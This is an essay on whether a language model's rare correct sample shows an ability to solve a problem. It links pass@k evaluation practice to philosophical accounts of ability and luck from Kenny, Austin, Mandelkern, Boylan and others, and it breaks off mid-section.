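# Ability, reliability and lucky successes in sampled language models

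## What is in question when one sample out of many is correct?

A language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. It usually chooses the continuation partly at random, so it may get a mathematics problem wrong the first time and right the second. On a hard enough problem, it may go wrong 999 times and then produce a correct solution. Does that one solution show that the model can solve the problem? People who test AI systems need an answer because they report what models can and cannot do. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1950s about what, if anything, a lucky success shows about a person's abilities.

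Some researchers say, usually in passing, that one correct sample shows that a model has the ability to solve a problem. In *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, Le, Hua and Chawla (2026) propose a way to train models on questions that the models almost always get wrong. In an appendix on measurement, they write that a model might fail a difficult question on a single attempt and "still possess the latent ability to solve it given more tries". They therefore let each model answer every question eight times and count a question as solved if any answer is correct. This is a pass@k score, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with k = 8. In their view, a solved question shows that a correct line of reasoning exists among the outputs the model might produce.

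If a model produced a correct output, then that output was among those it could produce. Concluding from this that the model has an ability, latent or otherwise, requires an argument, and it helps to look first at what happens when a model answers.

### How a model draws an answer

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe the core of a language model as a mathematical function. It takes the list of tokens so far and returns a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A further procedure turns the scores into probabilities, typically with this formula, where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is a setting called the temperature:

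$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The program then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the function again on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a marker that ends the output or reaches a length limit. Many current models write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before giving a final answer, which takes many random picks. Rybin, in *Understanding LLM Math Capabilities via Search*, puts ten minutes of reasoning at 30,000 tokens. One unusual pick early on can change all the text after it.

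A complete output drawn in this way is a sample. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it. Some of the possible outputs solve the problem and the rest don't. Add up the probabilities of all those that do, and the total is the model's success probability on that prompt:

$$p = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \; \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

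Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an output and $y_t$ the token in position $t$. There are far too many outputs to compute this sum directly, so testers estimate $p$ by drawing samples and counting the correct ones. The function, the prompt and the settings determine $p$, so it has a definite value whether or not anyone estimates it.

The sampling settings affect $p$. At temperature 1, a token that scores one point above another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. At 0.6, the temperature Le and colleagues used to test their models, it is about 5.3 times as likely. They also sampled only from the most probable tokens, those that together make up 95% of the probability, so an output that needs a rarer token at any point can never appear. A program that always takes the highest-scoring token produces the same output every time (hardware quirks aside), so $p$ is either 0 or 1.

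Harding and Sharadin count only the core function as the model, and they treat the temperature, the sampling rule and the wording of the prompt as background conditions. On that convention, a model has a separate $p$ on a problem for each choice of conditions, including how much computation it may spend on its answer. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can lie exactly distance 1 apart. The company measured how often its models succeed on that problem, at several levels of computation, only after it had verified the proof.

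### One success in a thousand

Suppose that a model's success probability on some problem is one in a thousand, under settings that nobody changes. A tester draws 1,000 samples. Each draw uses fresh random numbers and starts again from the bare prompt, so earlier failures make no difference to later samples. The chance that all 1,000 fail is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

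$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.632,$$

or 63%. (Exactly one success has a probability of about 37%, and two or more about 26%.) A tester who stops at 693 samples has an even chance of having seen a success by then, and one with the patience for 2,995 has a 95% chance. With eight samples the chance is 0.8%.

That last figure raises a problem for the phrase "latent ability". Le and colleagues compare their method with standard training methods, which draw eight answers to each training question. If all eight fail, Le and colleagues class the question as too difficult because it "exceeds the base model's current capability", where the base model is the model before this training. A problem with $p$ = 0.001 would be classed this way 99% of the time, yet the model will probably solve it given enough tries. So the same problem can exceed the model's current capability and fall within its latent ability.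 This may not be a contradiction, but if it isn't, the two terms need different definitions, and the paper gives only a test for each.

Success probabilities this low are realistic. Rybin estimates that GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model, solves minor open problems in mathematics in 0.4% of single attempts, or one in 250. A footnote in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives an example very similar to the running one. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and Epoch AI looks for those "within reach" of current models by checking which ones any model has solved at least once. The footnote describes a hypothetical problem that takes ten steps, where the model gets each step right half the time. Then $p$ is $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, and 709 samples give roughly an even chance of a success.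 The author would still want to count that problem as within reach.

The article restricts this reasoning to tests on which random guessing scores about zero, and the restriction matters. Le and colleagues' tests include the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one of those numbers at random would be right one time in a thousand. Its $p$ would be nearly the same as that of a model that works through ten steps and usually gets one wrong, so $p$ alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

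### Three things that "it can solve the problem" may mean

Someone who says of the model in the running example that "it can solve the problem" may mean that the next sample might be correct, that the model itself can solve this problem, or that it can solve problems of this kind.

The claim about the draw is very weak. The formula above gives every token some probability, however tiny. Unless the sampling rule cuts off the rare ones, any text that fits within the length limit might come out, including a correct proof of any theorem that has a short enough proof. (Strictly speaking, computers usually compute their "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed. Once somebody has chosen the seed, the next sample is already settled, and whether it "can" be correct depends on whether the speaker is holding the seed fixed.)

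Success on one problem gives little support to the much broader claim that a model can solve problems of that kind. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, using a program to check every proof. The model made repeated attempts, with varying budgets and set-ups. It settled one conjecture in six attempts out of six, another in four out of four, a third in two out of four, and two more in one out of three each. On 56 of the others, it failed in all 172 completed attempts. Anyone who heard only about the six out of six would badly overestimate the model's performance on open Erdős problems. Public announcements, which Adamczewski and Bloom call "a numerator without a denominator", encourage this mistake because they seldom mention the failures.

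Researchers who write that a model "can solve" something often mean the claim about this problem, and they tend to accept one success as enough for it. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, had models attempt tasks at a computer's command line 32 times each. They distinguish tasks that a model "can solve but does not solve reliably" from tasks outside its reach at that number of attempts. On one task a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, succeeded once in 32 attempts, where the much stronger GLM-5.2 succeeded 29 times. That one success puts the task among those the small model can solve. (When the researchers had the small model grade its own 32 attempts, it scored 31 of them as successes, so it could hardly have said which one had worked.)

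The same usage appears in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of whether models can state precisely, in a formal language, what a program should do. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex solved 439 of 581 problems in at least one of three attempts but only 202 in all three, and the paper concludes that "even when the model can solve a problem, it often does so unreliably". Some models show no such gap. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems in one set in each of three runs, while GPT-6 Sol solved 24 at least once and 16 every time.

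*SWE-Proof* (2026) is unusual in not giving a simple yes or no on whether a capability is present. It too concerns writing formal specifications, in this case for reported faults in real software. It covers four verification programs, with four independent runs of most set-ups for Nagini and one run each for the other three. Its appendix describes the capability on half of the problems as neither present nor absent but "a coin whose bias sits somewhere in the middle".

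### General and specific ability

Philosophers distinguish between general and specific abilities, and this distinction fits two of the three claims fairly well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) explains it with two tennis players. One is standing at the service line with a ball and a racquet, and nothing prevents her from serving, so she has the specific ability to serve. The other has the same training but is miles from the nearest court, with no racquet or ball. She can't serve now, but she has the general ability to serve, which she keeps even when she has no chance to use it. Harding and Sharadin draw much the same distinction with baseball. "Jian can hit a home run" ascribes a general ability, and "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" a specific one.

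"This draw can succeed" is a claim about a specific ability, if it concerns an ability at all, and "it can solve problems of this kind" is a claim about a general one. "It can solve this problem" lies between the two. It is far narrower than most claims about general abilities because the prompt is fixed to the last character. But it isn't tied to one occasion, since the model can be given the same prompt repeatedly and has the same chance $p$ of success each time.

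The nearest equivalent in tennis would be a machine that sends exactly the same ball a thousand times to a player who never tires and forgets every shot. But people remember their failed attempts at a problem when they try it again, so a thousand attempts by one person are never a thousand draws from the same distribution. This is probably why a distinction made for people has no obvious place for repeated sampling from a model. The closest match in the encyclopedia is what the philosopher Simon Kittle calls a "local" ability, which can be exercised only in a narrow range of circumstances. An ability to solve one exact problem would be about as local as a general ability can be.

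If the claim is about this problem and $p$ is one in a thousand, theories of ability suggest two answers. According to the possibility answer, someone can do a thing if and only if she does it in at least one relevant possible situation. On the best-known version, the context of the conversation determines which situations are relevant. If all thousand draws are relevant, one correct sample is enough, and the model can solve the problem. According to the reliability answer, someone has an ability only if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she tries. One success per thousand attempts is below almost any threshold, so the model can't solve the problem. Its correct sample is like the throw of Anthony Kenny's hopeless darts player, who hits the bull once in a lifetime.

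## Why would a lucky success not show an ability?

Kenny introduced his darts player in the mid-1970s, in an argument that ability isn't a kind of possibility. Several philosophers thought it was. In 1951 Georg Henrik von Wright suggested that "Jones can speak German" means that it is possible for Jones to make himself understood in German. David Lewis added in 1976 that the context of a conversation determines which facts the speakers hold fixed. He wrote that, unlike an ape, he can speak Finnish if only the facts about his larynx and nervous system count, but not if his lack of training counts too. Mandelkern (2024), in *Week 1*, a seminar handout on ability, traces this idea into linguistics, where it became part of the standard treatment of "can". On this view, the possibility account, success in a single relevant situation is enough for ability.

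Logicians write ◇A for "it is possible that A", and they call a complete way things might be a possible world. ◇A is true in a world if A is true in at least one of the worlds relevant to it. If the "can" of ability is a ◇, then the laws of ◇ must hold for it. Kenny picked out laws of ◇ and looked for people whose abilities don't fit them, so his argument doesn't need a rival theory of ability.

### Doing something by luck

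One of the laws is A → ◇A: if something happens, it is possible. For ability, this means that whoever does something can do it. On the usual possibility account, there can't be an exception. The relevant worlds are the ones that share certain facts with the actual world, such as the agent's strength and training, and the actual world shares all its facts with itself. So the actual world is always relevant, and whatever the agent does there, she does in at least one relevant world. (The success principle is slightly weaker, because it covers only people who were trying: whoever tries to do something and does it was able to do it.)

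Kenny's darts player can't repeat his one hit, because "he does not have the ability to hit the bull". Kenny also used himself as an example. He never knew whether "seize" was an exception to the rule about "i" before "e", so he guessed, and half the time he was right. He argued that each time he guessed right, he spelled the word correctly although he couldn't spell it. He also mentioned Pope Pius XII, who used to address American servicemen in English. The Pope had learned the speech by heart with an elocutionist's help, and he couldn't speak English in the normal sense.

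The darts player almost never succeeds, but the speller succeeds every other time, so rarity can't explain both cases. Kenny explained them by luck. He thought that anyone could invent similar counterexamples for anything people sometimes do by luck rather than skill. He accepted that one success is sometimes enough to show an ability. If a man pushes his wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls, doing it once shows that he can, because nobody does that by luck. But A → ◇A is a law of ability only if one success is *always* enough.

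In *Chance, Ability, and Control* (2024), Mandelkern points out that Kenny conflates two questions. The remark that the darts player can't repeat his feat concerns a general ability, and nobody thinks that one bullseye shows that a person can hit bullseyes in general. The remark about "each such occasion" concerns a specific ability, and the dispute is about whether Kenny could spell "seize" on the occasion when he guessed right. Kenny's answer makes sense if one accepts the control condition, the thesis that one is able to do something only if doing it is under one's control. Mandelkern now rejects that condition and accepts the success principle. Schwarz, in *Ability and Possibility* (2020), suspects that "able" is ambiguous, and that an accidental success is enough on one reading but not on a stronger one.

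A defender of the possibility account could try to get Kenny's verdict by choosing the relevant worlds more carefully. In Mandelkern's handout, a player called Susie hits the bull about once in a thousand throws, more or less at random. If the relevant worlds need only share her physique and surroundings with the actual world, she hits the bull in some of them. The account then implies that she can hit it, which many people would hesitate to say. If the worlds must share so many facts that she misses in all of them, the account implies that she can't hit it, which is odd to say while admitting that she might.

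Another option is to give up the law A → ◇A. The weakest standard system of modal logic, K, doesn't contain it, because K allows for worlds that aren't relevant to themselves. Perhaps only worlds where things go normally are relevant, which excludes worlds with flukes. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, consider this idea for a version of Susie who is a small child and rarely hits the board. They find that it rules out too much. Susie speaks English, so she can say "The world is everything that is the case". But it would be at least as abnormal for a small child to say that as for her to hit the bull, so if abnormal worlds don't count, the idea wrongly implies that she can't say it.

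### Red or black

Even if the move to K worked for flukes, it wouldn't help with Kenny's pack of cards. The law at issue there is ◇(A ∨ B) → (◇A ∨ ◇B), where ∨ means "or". That is, if it is possible that A or B happens, then A is possible or B is possible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this law is provable in K, so anyone who treats "can" as a standard ◇ is committed to it.

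Given a pack of cards, Kenny says, he can pick out on request a card that is either black or red. He can't pick out a red card on request, and he can't pick out a black card on request. (He must be picking without seeing the faces.) On the possibility account, those three claims can't all be true:

1. Kenny can pick a card that is red or black.
2. So there is a relevant world, *w*, in which he picks a card that is red or black.
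3. In *w* he picks one particular card, and it has one particular colour. So either he picks a red card in *w* or he picks a black card in *w*.
4. If he picks a red card in *w*, then there is a relevant world in which he picks a red card, and so he can pick a red card.
5. If he picks a black card in *w*, then in the same way he can pick a black card.
6. So he can pick a red card, or he can pick a black card.

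Kenny accepts the first line and denies the last. None of the steps depends on which worlds are relevant, so restricting the worlds won't block the argument. The argument works because, on the possibility account, what happens in a single world is enough to establish an ability, and in a single world the card already has a colour. Kenny made the same point with darts. A player may be quite sure of hitting the board but not at all sure of obeying either the command "Hit the top half" or "Hit the bottom half". He concluded that if possible worlds capture what a possibility is, then ability "is not any kind of possibility".

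The card example is also evidence against the success principle. In Mandelkern's version, Alice is about to draw a card at random. She needs a heart or a club to win, so she is trying to draw a red card and also a black one. She will draw one or the other. The success principle therefore implies that she has at least one of two abilities, to draw a red card or to draw a black one, though nobody can tell her which.

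Kenny also argued against the law ◇A → ◇(A ∨ B). He wrote that the President of the United States can bring it about that Moscow is destroyed, but can't bring it about that Moscow is either destroyed or not destroyed. In his handout, Mandelkern accepts this for "can bring it about that", the phrase Kenny used throughout, but doubts that it carries over to plain "can".

Kenny also suggested that a better theory might separate possibility from action by adding an operator D for "bring it about that". "I can bring it about that p" then becomes ◇Dp, or "it is possible that I bring about p". Later philosophers have tried several ways of defining D.

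### The missed putt

On the older conditional account, which goes back at least to David Hume, S can do A provided that S would do A if S tried. This fits Kenny's card example, at least on Lewis's theory of conditionals. If Alice tried to draw a card, she would draw a red or a black one, but it isn't true that she would draw a red one, or that she would draw a black one. The account doesn't fit Kenny's view that a fluke doesn't show an ability. When the darts player tries and hits the bull, it is true on most theories of conditionals that he hits it if he tries, so the account implies that he was able to hit it.

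J. L. Austin's golfer raises the opposite problem. He is a good golfer who tries to hole a short, easy putt and misses, though he could have holed it. Because he tried and missed, it is false that he would have holed it if he had tried, so the conditional account implies that he wasn't able to. If Austin and Kenny are both right, a single attempt can neither establish an ability nor refute it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the possible reply that the golfer lacked the specific ability to hole that putt but kept his general ability to hole putts like it. Mandelkern and colleagues aren't satisfied with this. They think that when a skilled golfer has just missed, "Jones was able to make that shot at that time" still has a true reading. They also find nothing wrong with saying beforehand that Jones is able to make the shot but might miss.

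### From one world to a set of worlds

Mark Brown, in *On the Logic of Ability* (1988), kept possible worlds but changed what an ability rests on. In place of single relevant worlds, he used relevant sets of worlds:

$$\text{S can bring it about that } A \iff \text{there is a relevant set } K \text{ such that } A \text{ is true in every world in } K$$

The condition combines "there is", as in possibility, with "every", as in necessity. We can naturally think of each set as all the ways that one course of action might turn out.

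Whatever the darts player does with his dart, the throw might turn out in many ways, most of them misses. No set of worlds contains only hits, so he can't hit the bull, even in the world where he does hit it. For the card drawer, the set contains 52 worlds, one for each card in the deck. He draws a red or black card in all 52, a red card in 26 and a black card in the other 26. So he can draw a red or black card, but he can't draw a red one or a black one in particular. The argument set out above fails at its third line, because different worlds in the set can have cards of different colours.

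This gives exactly Kenny's verdicts, but only if we choose the right sets. Suppose the cards lie face down in a row and the seventh is red. In every world where Kenny takes the seventh card, he picks a red one. If those worlds form a relevant set, he can pick a red card after all. We still need to explain why "draw a card" gives us a relevant set and "take the seventh card" doesn't. The difference seems to have more to do with what Kenny knows than with what he can physically do.

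Requiring success in every world is also very demanding. A good golfer might miss even an easy putt, so the set of ways his stroke might turn out includes a miss. If that is the only set available, he can't hole the putt by this standard. We could require success in most worlds instead, but then we would have to say how many.

Mandelkern and colleagues raise a different objection, about the phrase "cannot but". If Ginger cannot but eat another cookie, she isn't able not to eat one. On Brown's condition, this means that every relevant set contains at least one world where she eats a cookie, so it means only that she *might* eat one, whatever she does. But someone who cannot but eat a cookie is going to eat one whatever she tries. Brown accepted this consequence of his condition, and Mandelkern and colleagues call it implausible.

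### Fusco's margin of error

Fusco (2020), in *Agential Free Choice*, treats ability as the possibility of a controlled performance, which is close to Kenny's own suggestion of ◇Dp. S can do A if and only if there is an open future in which A happens and S's powers guarantee that it happens. An open future is a way things might still go, given history so far. S's powers guarantee A in a future if A is true in every open future compatible with what those powers can settle there.

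She illustrates the account with a dartboard made of thin strips, numbered with the whole numbers, positive and negative. A player's margin of error, δ, is the greatest possible distance between the strip she aims for and the strip she hits. If she aims for strip *i*, the dart may land on any strip *j* with

$$|i - j| \le \delta$$

Suppose δ is 1 and she aims for strip 4. The dart may land on 3, 4 or 5. If it lands on 4, she has hit an even number, but her skill didn't rule out 3 or 5. The same goes for any strip she aims for, so she can't hit an even number and she can't hit an odd one, although she is certain to hit one or the other. She can hit a positive number by aiming for strip 2 or higher. With a margin of 2, she can hit a composite number (a product of smaller whole numbers) by aiming for 50, because 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52 are all composite. With a margin of 3, that throw might land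 on 47 or 53, which are prime.

Kenny's darts player has a margin much wider than the bull. He hits the bull in some open future, but his skill doesn't guarantee a hit in any of them, so he isn't able to hit it. This also fits what people say about coins. Fusco writes that somebody about to toss a fair coin should admit that she isn't able to flip it so that it comes up heads, although it might.

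The card case differs slightly from the cases of inexact aim that Fusco groups it with. A person who draws from a row of face-down cards can take exactly the card he reaches for, but he doesn't know which ones are red. On Fusco's account, ignorance doesn't take away this kind of ability. She discusses John, who is in a lift where the wires for the basement and first-floor buttons are crossed. He can get to the basement, in her sense, because there is an open future in which he presses the first-floor button. By the same reasoning, the person drawing can pick a red card, because there is an open future in which he takes the seventh card and it is red. Her account supports Kenny's verdict only if the person can't control which card he gets, for example because somebody else deals it from a shuffled pack.

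The golfer's miss doesn't settle whether he was able to hole the putt, because another future was open before he played, in which he may have concentrated harder and had a smaller margin of error. But if even his most careful stroke left a slight chance of missing, then no open future guaranteed success, so he would be unable to hole a putt that he holes 99 times in 100.

### Trying something else

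Mandelkern and colleagues modify the conditional account by changing what the agent has to try. On their act conditional analysis, S can do A if and only if there is some practically available action such that, if S tried to do *that*, S would do A. The available action may be A itself or a different one.

This handles some awkward cases. A healthy person called David can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and breathe abnormally. He can do it because doing something else, such as working on a paper, would lead him to breathe normally. Austin's golfer can be treated similarly. Suppose a freak gust of wind blew Jones's ball off course, and he would have made the shot if he had aimed to the right of a certain tree. Then he was able to make it, since aiming there was available to him. Milo, a worse golfer, would probably have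 missed even if he had tried to aim there, so we can't say the same of him.

They suggest that a lapse of attention works in much the same way, because an inattentive player may not have tried the exact stroke needed. But if a player tries exactly the right stroke and misses because his body is tired, they conclude that he wasn't able to make that particular shot. So they agree with Austin about some missed putts but not others.

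Mandelkern and colleagues' analysis doesn't give Kenny's verdict on the darts player. Before Susie throws, there may be no fact about whether she would hit the bullseye if she tried, so they hold that "Susie can hit the bullseye now" is neither clearly true nor clearly false. If she then throws and hits it, she tried something that led to a hit, so on this analysis she was able to hit it. Mandelkern drew this conclusion in 2024, though the original paper describes ability as a "hypothetical guarantee" and as a matter of control. The paper leaves open whether to also require that the success not be an accident.

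On this analysis, Susie has the general ability to hit bullseyes only if, in a suitable proportion of normal situations, some available action would lead to a hit. How large the proportion must be depends on the context, but one hit in a lifetime won't be enough.

The analysis has more trouble with the card drawer. It uses a theory of conditionals on which there is always a single closest world where the agent tries the action. This lets it handle "cannot but", because whatever Ginger tries, she eats a cookie in the closest world where she tries it, not just in one of several. But the card has only one colour in a single world, so for specific abilities the argument from "he can draw a red or black card now" to "he can draw a red card now, or he can draw a black card now" is valid again. Mandelkern and colleagues accept this and hold that the conclusion is true, although there may be no fact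 about which part of it is true. For general abilities the argument is invalid, as Kenny wanted, since the card may be red in half of the normal situations and black in the other half.

Fusco's coin example makes that reply hard to accept. Someone says that she can flip the coin so that it lands heads, or she can flip it so that it lands tails, but when asked which, she says she has no idea. Fusco takes the strangeness of this as a sign that both halves of her claim are false.

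Whether someone can do something also depends on which actions are practically available to them. Suppose Lizzie faces a hundred buttons and doesn't know which one wins a prize. If "press button seven" is an available action and seven is the winner, then she can win. In one sense that is right, and a bystander who knows the answer might say, "She can win, she just has to press seven." But suppose the buttons are in a falling plane, where one turns on the autopilot and the rest ignite the fuel. If Lizzie told the crew that she could turn on the autopilot, they would be right to blame her afterwards. So Mandelkern and colleagues add that an action is normally available only if the agent could reasonably decide on it as a way of reaching the goal, which requires her to know that it would work. Whether Lizzie can win then depends on whether the speaker has in mind what she knows or all the facts.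 The same distinction applies to the seventh card.

Mandelkern later described a difficulty with this flexibility. Suppose there are ten buttons and Jim doesn't know which one turns on the autopilot. What is the chance that he can turn it on? One in ten is a natural answer, and so is 100%, since he only has to press the right one. But if the available actions were grouped in pairs, such as "press one or two" and "press three or four", the answer should be about 50%, and nobody seems to understand the question that way. Mandelkern proposes allowing only the broadest and the narrowest ways of dividing up the actions, and he admits that this proposal is vague.

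The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "practically available" is itself a notion of ability. It uses the philosopher Keith Lehrer's example of a man with such a horror of red sweets that he can't bring himself to touch one. Taking a sweet is available to other people but not to him, and the natural explanation is that they can take one and he can't, which is what the analysis was supposed to explain. Mandelkern and colleagues concede that facts about abilities may affect what is available, but reply that they want to clarify the meaning of "can", not define it without reference to ability.

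That is a reasonable reply for a theory of meaning, but it makes the analysis less useful to anyone who wants to find out whether a person has an ability. The problem is worse in some cases than in others. With a clumsy darts player, the question is mostly what would happen if he tried, and we can investigate that without first deciding what he is able to do. With the cards and the sweets, the verdict depends on what is available. The objection is stronger against Fusco's account, because its definition refers to the agent's powers, and we need to know what those powers can guarantee before we can say anything even about the darts player.

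## Why might doing something once show that one can do it?

It would be odd to tell a darts player who has just hit the bull that he wasn't able to hit it. J. L. Austin used a missed putt to challenge the conditional account, but Boylan, in *Does Success Entail Ability?*, quotes him as saying that the golfer's ability "follows merely from the premise" that he holes the putt. If so, the success principle is true, and Kenny was wrong about flukes on particular occasions. Two accounts of "can" that disagree about much else both imply the principle.

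### Two accounts, one principle

Mandelkern traces the possibility account to Hilpinen (1969), Lewis (1976) and the linguist Angelika Kratzer (1977, 1981), and writes it as a truth condition:

$$\text{S can do } A \text{ in } w \iff \text{there is a } w' \text{ such that } w\,R_c\,w' \text{ and S does } A \text{ in } w'$$

Here $w$ is the world we are talking about, and $R_c$ links it to the worlds relevant in context $c$. If Flo is a penguin, she flies in none of those worlds, so she can't fly. If she is a swallow with nothing in her way, she flies in some of them, so she can.

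Lewis's remark about Finnish showed that whether we say someone can do something depends on which facts we hold fixed. In Boylan's example, we might say that Alice can make ratatouille if we are asked which dishes she knows how to cook, but we would say that she can't if we are asked what to have for dinner and there are no aubergines in the house.

No context makes it true that people can't do what they actually do, because the actual world is always relevant. If Lewis had once said a correct Finnish sentence by luck, it would be true that he could say that sentence on that occasion, whichever facts we counted as relevant. So the possibility account implies the success principle.

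The simple conditional account also implies that anyone who tries to do something and succeeds can do it, since on most theories of conditionals, if she tries and succeeds, then "she succeeds if she tries" is true. But this argument covers only people who try. Suppose Susie is in a lift with crossed wires, like John's, and she presses 3 and arrives at 2. If she had tried to go to the second floor, she would have ended up on the third. So the account implies that she couldn't go to the second floor, even though she did.

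The two accounts also disagree about what is true before anyone acts. Susie is a child who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. On the possibility account, it is certain that she can hit it on her next throw, because nothing about her or the board rules it out. On the conditional account, she can hit it only if it is true that she will hit it if she tries, and nobody is certain of that.

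### Before the wave and after it

Boylan describes himself dashing into the sea with a surfboard as a great wave rises. If he says "I can surf that wave" at that point, he is making the strong claim that surfing it is within his control, and the people on the beach may well doubt him. If he then rides the wave in, they have to concede that he was able to, even though his skill hasn't changed in the meantime.

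He finds a second pattern that supports the success principle. "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will" sounds absurd, and so does "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I might". So "can't" seems to rule out "will", which in classical logic is equivalent to "will" guaranteeing "can".

Still, Boylan rejects the principle. He imagines a poor darts player who never misses the board but can't control which part of it he hits. If the board is divided into a million numbered regions, the player knows that he will hit region 1, or region 2, or one of the others. By the success principle, he can hit region 1, or he can hit region 2, and so on, so there is a particular region that he can hit. Boylan says that this claim would be "an incredible boast" from such a player.

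To keep all of this, Boylan allows some claims about ability to be neither true nor false. He models this on a view about the future that goes back to Aristotle. If a ruler is going to toss a coin tonight to decide whether to fight at sea tomorrow, then "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" is indeterminate today. Yet after the battle, people say that the prediction was right. On Boylan's account, "she can hit the bullseye" is true if some action available to her would settle that she hits it, false if every available action would settle that she doesn't, and indeterminate otherwise. Alice has mastered a shot that always hits the bullseye, so she can hit it. Carol misses the whole board whatever she does, so she can't. Billy has several shots that might hit but none that is sure to, so it is indeterminate whether he can.

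If Billy now hits the bull, the success principle has failed, since it wasn't true beforehand that he could. But if it is true that he can't hit it, he still won't, because "can't" is true only when every action available to him leads to a miss. Once the dart is in the board, it is settled that an action available to him led to a hit, so it is true that he *was* able to hit the bull.

This standard for "can" might seem absurdly high. Someone who says "I can pick you up from work" has no action that guarantees it, since the car might break down. Boylan replies that in most conversations people take it for granted that the car will work, just as they do when they say "I will pick you up". The reply may also help with the golfer who holes 99 putts in 100, but it leaves open how rare a failure has to be before speakers may ignore it, which was the difficulty in the golfer's case.

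The evidence from the past tense is also open to some doubt. "Ginger was able to make the shot" often just means that she made it. In *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, Santorio suspects that this use distorts the judgements Boylan relies on. If so, someone who agrees that the surfer was able to ride the wave may be agreeing only that he rode it.

### Taking control for granted

Boylan leaves open where the indeterminacy comes from. One of his three suggestions is that a claim about ability has a presupposition, a condition that must hold for the claim to be true or false. "Ben knows that Clem won" and "Ben doesn't know that Clem won" both presuppose that Clem won. Adding "not" denies what a sentence asserts but leaves its presupposition in place.

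Mandelkern describes Boylan and Santorio as holding that "S is able to do A" asserts that S's doing A is possible and presupposes that it is under S's control. This description fits Santorio's paper better than Boylan's. In Santorio's paper, "Ava is able to hit the bullseye" asserts that she hits it in some relevant world. It presupposes that in every relevant world where she hits it, some state of hers, such as her intention to throw, is enough to cause the hit in favourable conditions. If Ava is a beginner, the asserted part is true, but the presupposition fails because any hit would also need luck. So the sentence and its negation are both neither true nor false. Santorio points out that "Ava can hit the bull's eye on this throw—sometimes beginners are lucky!" sounds fine, but sounds wrong with "is able to" in place of "can".

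In a later paper, *Ability as Dependence Modality*, Santorio is less sure that this background condition is a presupposition, because it doesn't behave like one in some "if" clauses. He also denies that the condition has to do with control, since people are able to fall asleep quickly or fight off a virus without controlling either. He thinks the relevant condition is that the outcome depends on the person's own features, given the laws of nature and some background facts that the context supplies.

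Schwarz, in *Santorio on being neither able nor unable*, objects that this leaves far too much to context. Santorio notices that "Ava is able to win the lottery" sounds odd, but less so if only people whose names begin with "A" are allowed to win. He explains this by adding to the background facts that her ticket is drawn. Schwarz replies that if the background may include that, it may also include the fact that a mediocre darts player hits the bullseye, which would make her able to hit it. Without some limit on what counts as background, we can't use the account to settle ordinary cases, because we would have to decide whether someone has an ability before choosing the background facts.

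### What is the chance that Susie can hit it?

Boylan and Mandelkern co-wrote the paper that proposed the act conditional analysis, but they have since come to opposite conclusions about flukes. In *Chance, Ability, and Control*, Mandelkern considers how likely ability claims are to be true, rather than whether they are true. Suppose Susie is going to throw a dart at 3 pm. He thinks the chance that she will be able to hit a bullseye then is obviously 0.1%. Similarly, if Ludwig would have a 20% chance of getting through Beethoven's *Hammerklavier* sonata at an audition without a mistake, there is a 20% chance that he can do it. If Ginger makes a tenth of her free throws, there is a 10% chance that she can make one now.

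These answers are a problem for the control condition. Susie clearly lacks control over whether she hits the bullseye, so if ability required control, the chance that she is able to hit it would be zero. The same goes for accounts on which ability requires succeeding often enough, because she plainly doesn't. Mandelkern can lower her success rate as far as he likes, so it doesn't help to reply that a 0.1% rate might amount to a little control. However small the chance that she hits the bullseye if she tries, the chance that she is able to hit it seems to be at least as large.

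If control is only a presupposition, the question about Susie should sound defective. Suppose Liam has never missed a rent payment, and somebody asks how likely he is to miss *another* one. We would either reject the question or answer that there is no chance. But the answer to the question about Susie is 0.1%, which neither response gives. Ignoring the presupposition doesn't give 0.1% either, because it leaves only the claim that a hit is possible, which is certain.

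Boylan's account may avoid this problem. Anyone who thinks that "the coin will land heads" is indeterminate before the toss still has to explain why we give it a 50% chance. The same explanation could apply to the 0.1% chance we give to Susie's being able to hit the bullseye. *Knowing How Is Knowing How You Are (or Could Have Been) Able* (Boylan 2024) also leaves open whether the indeterminacy might be "even epistemic", a matter of what we are in a position to know. If it is, then it may already be true or false that Susie can hit the bullseye, and much of Boylan's disagreement with Mandelkern disappears.

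Mandelkern also uses these chances to argue for the success principle. By a law of probability, if one claim entails another, the second is at least as likely as the first. In all his cases, the chance that someone is able to do something is at least as high as the chance that she will try to do it and succeed, as we would expect if trying and succeeding entailed being able. This doesn't prove the principle, since one claim can be more likely than another without following from it. But control accounts wrongly make ability less likely than success. They imply that Susie has a 0.1% chance of hitting the bullseye and no chance of being able to hit it.

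### Are we only judging whether she will hit it?

If Susie is certain to throw, the chance that she *will* hit the bullseye is also 0.1%. So perhaps when asked what she is able to do, people answer the easier question of what she will do. Mandelkern tests this with cases in which the two chances differ.

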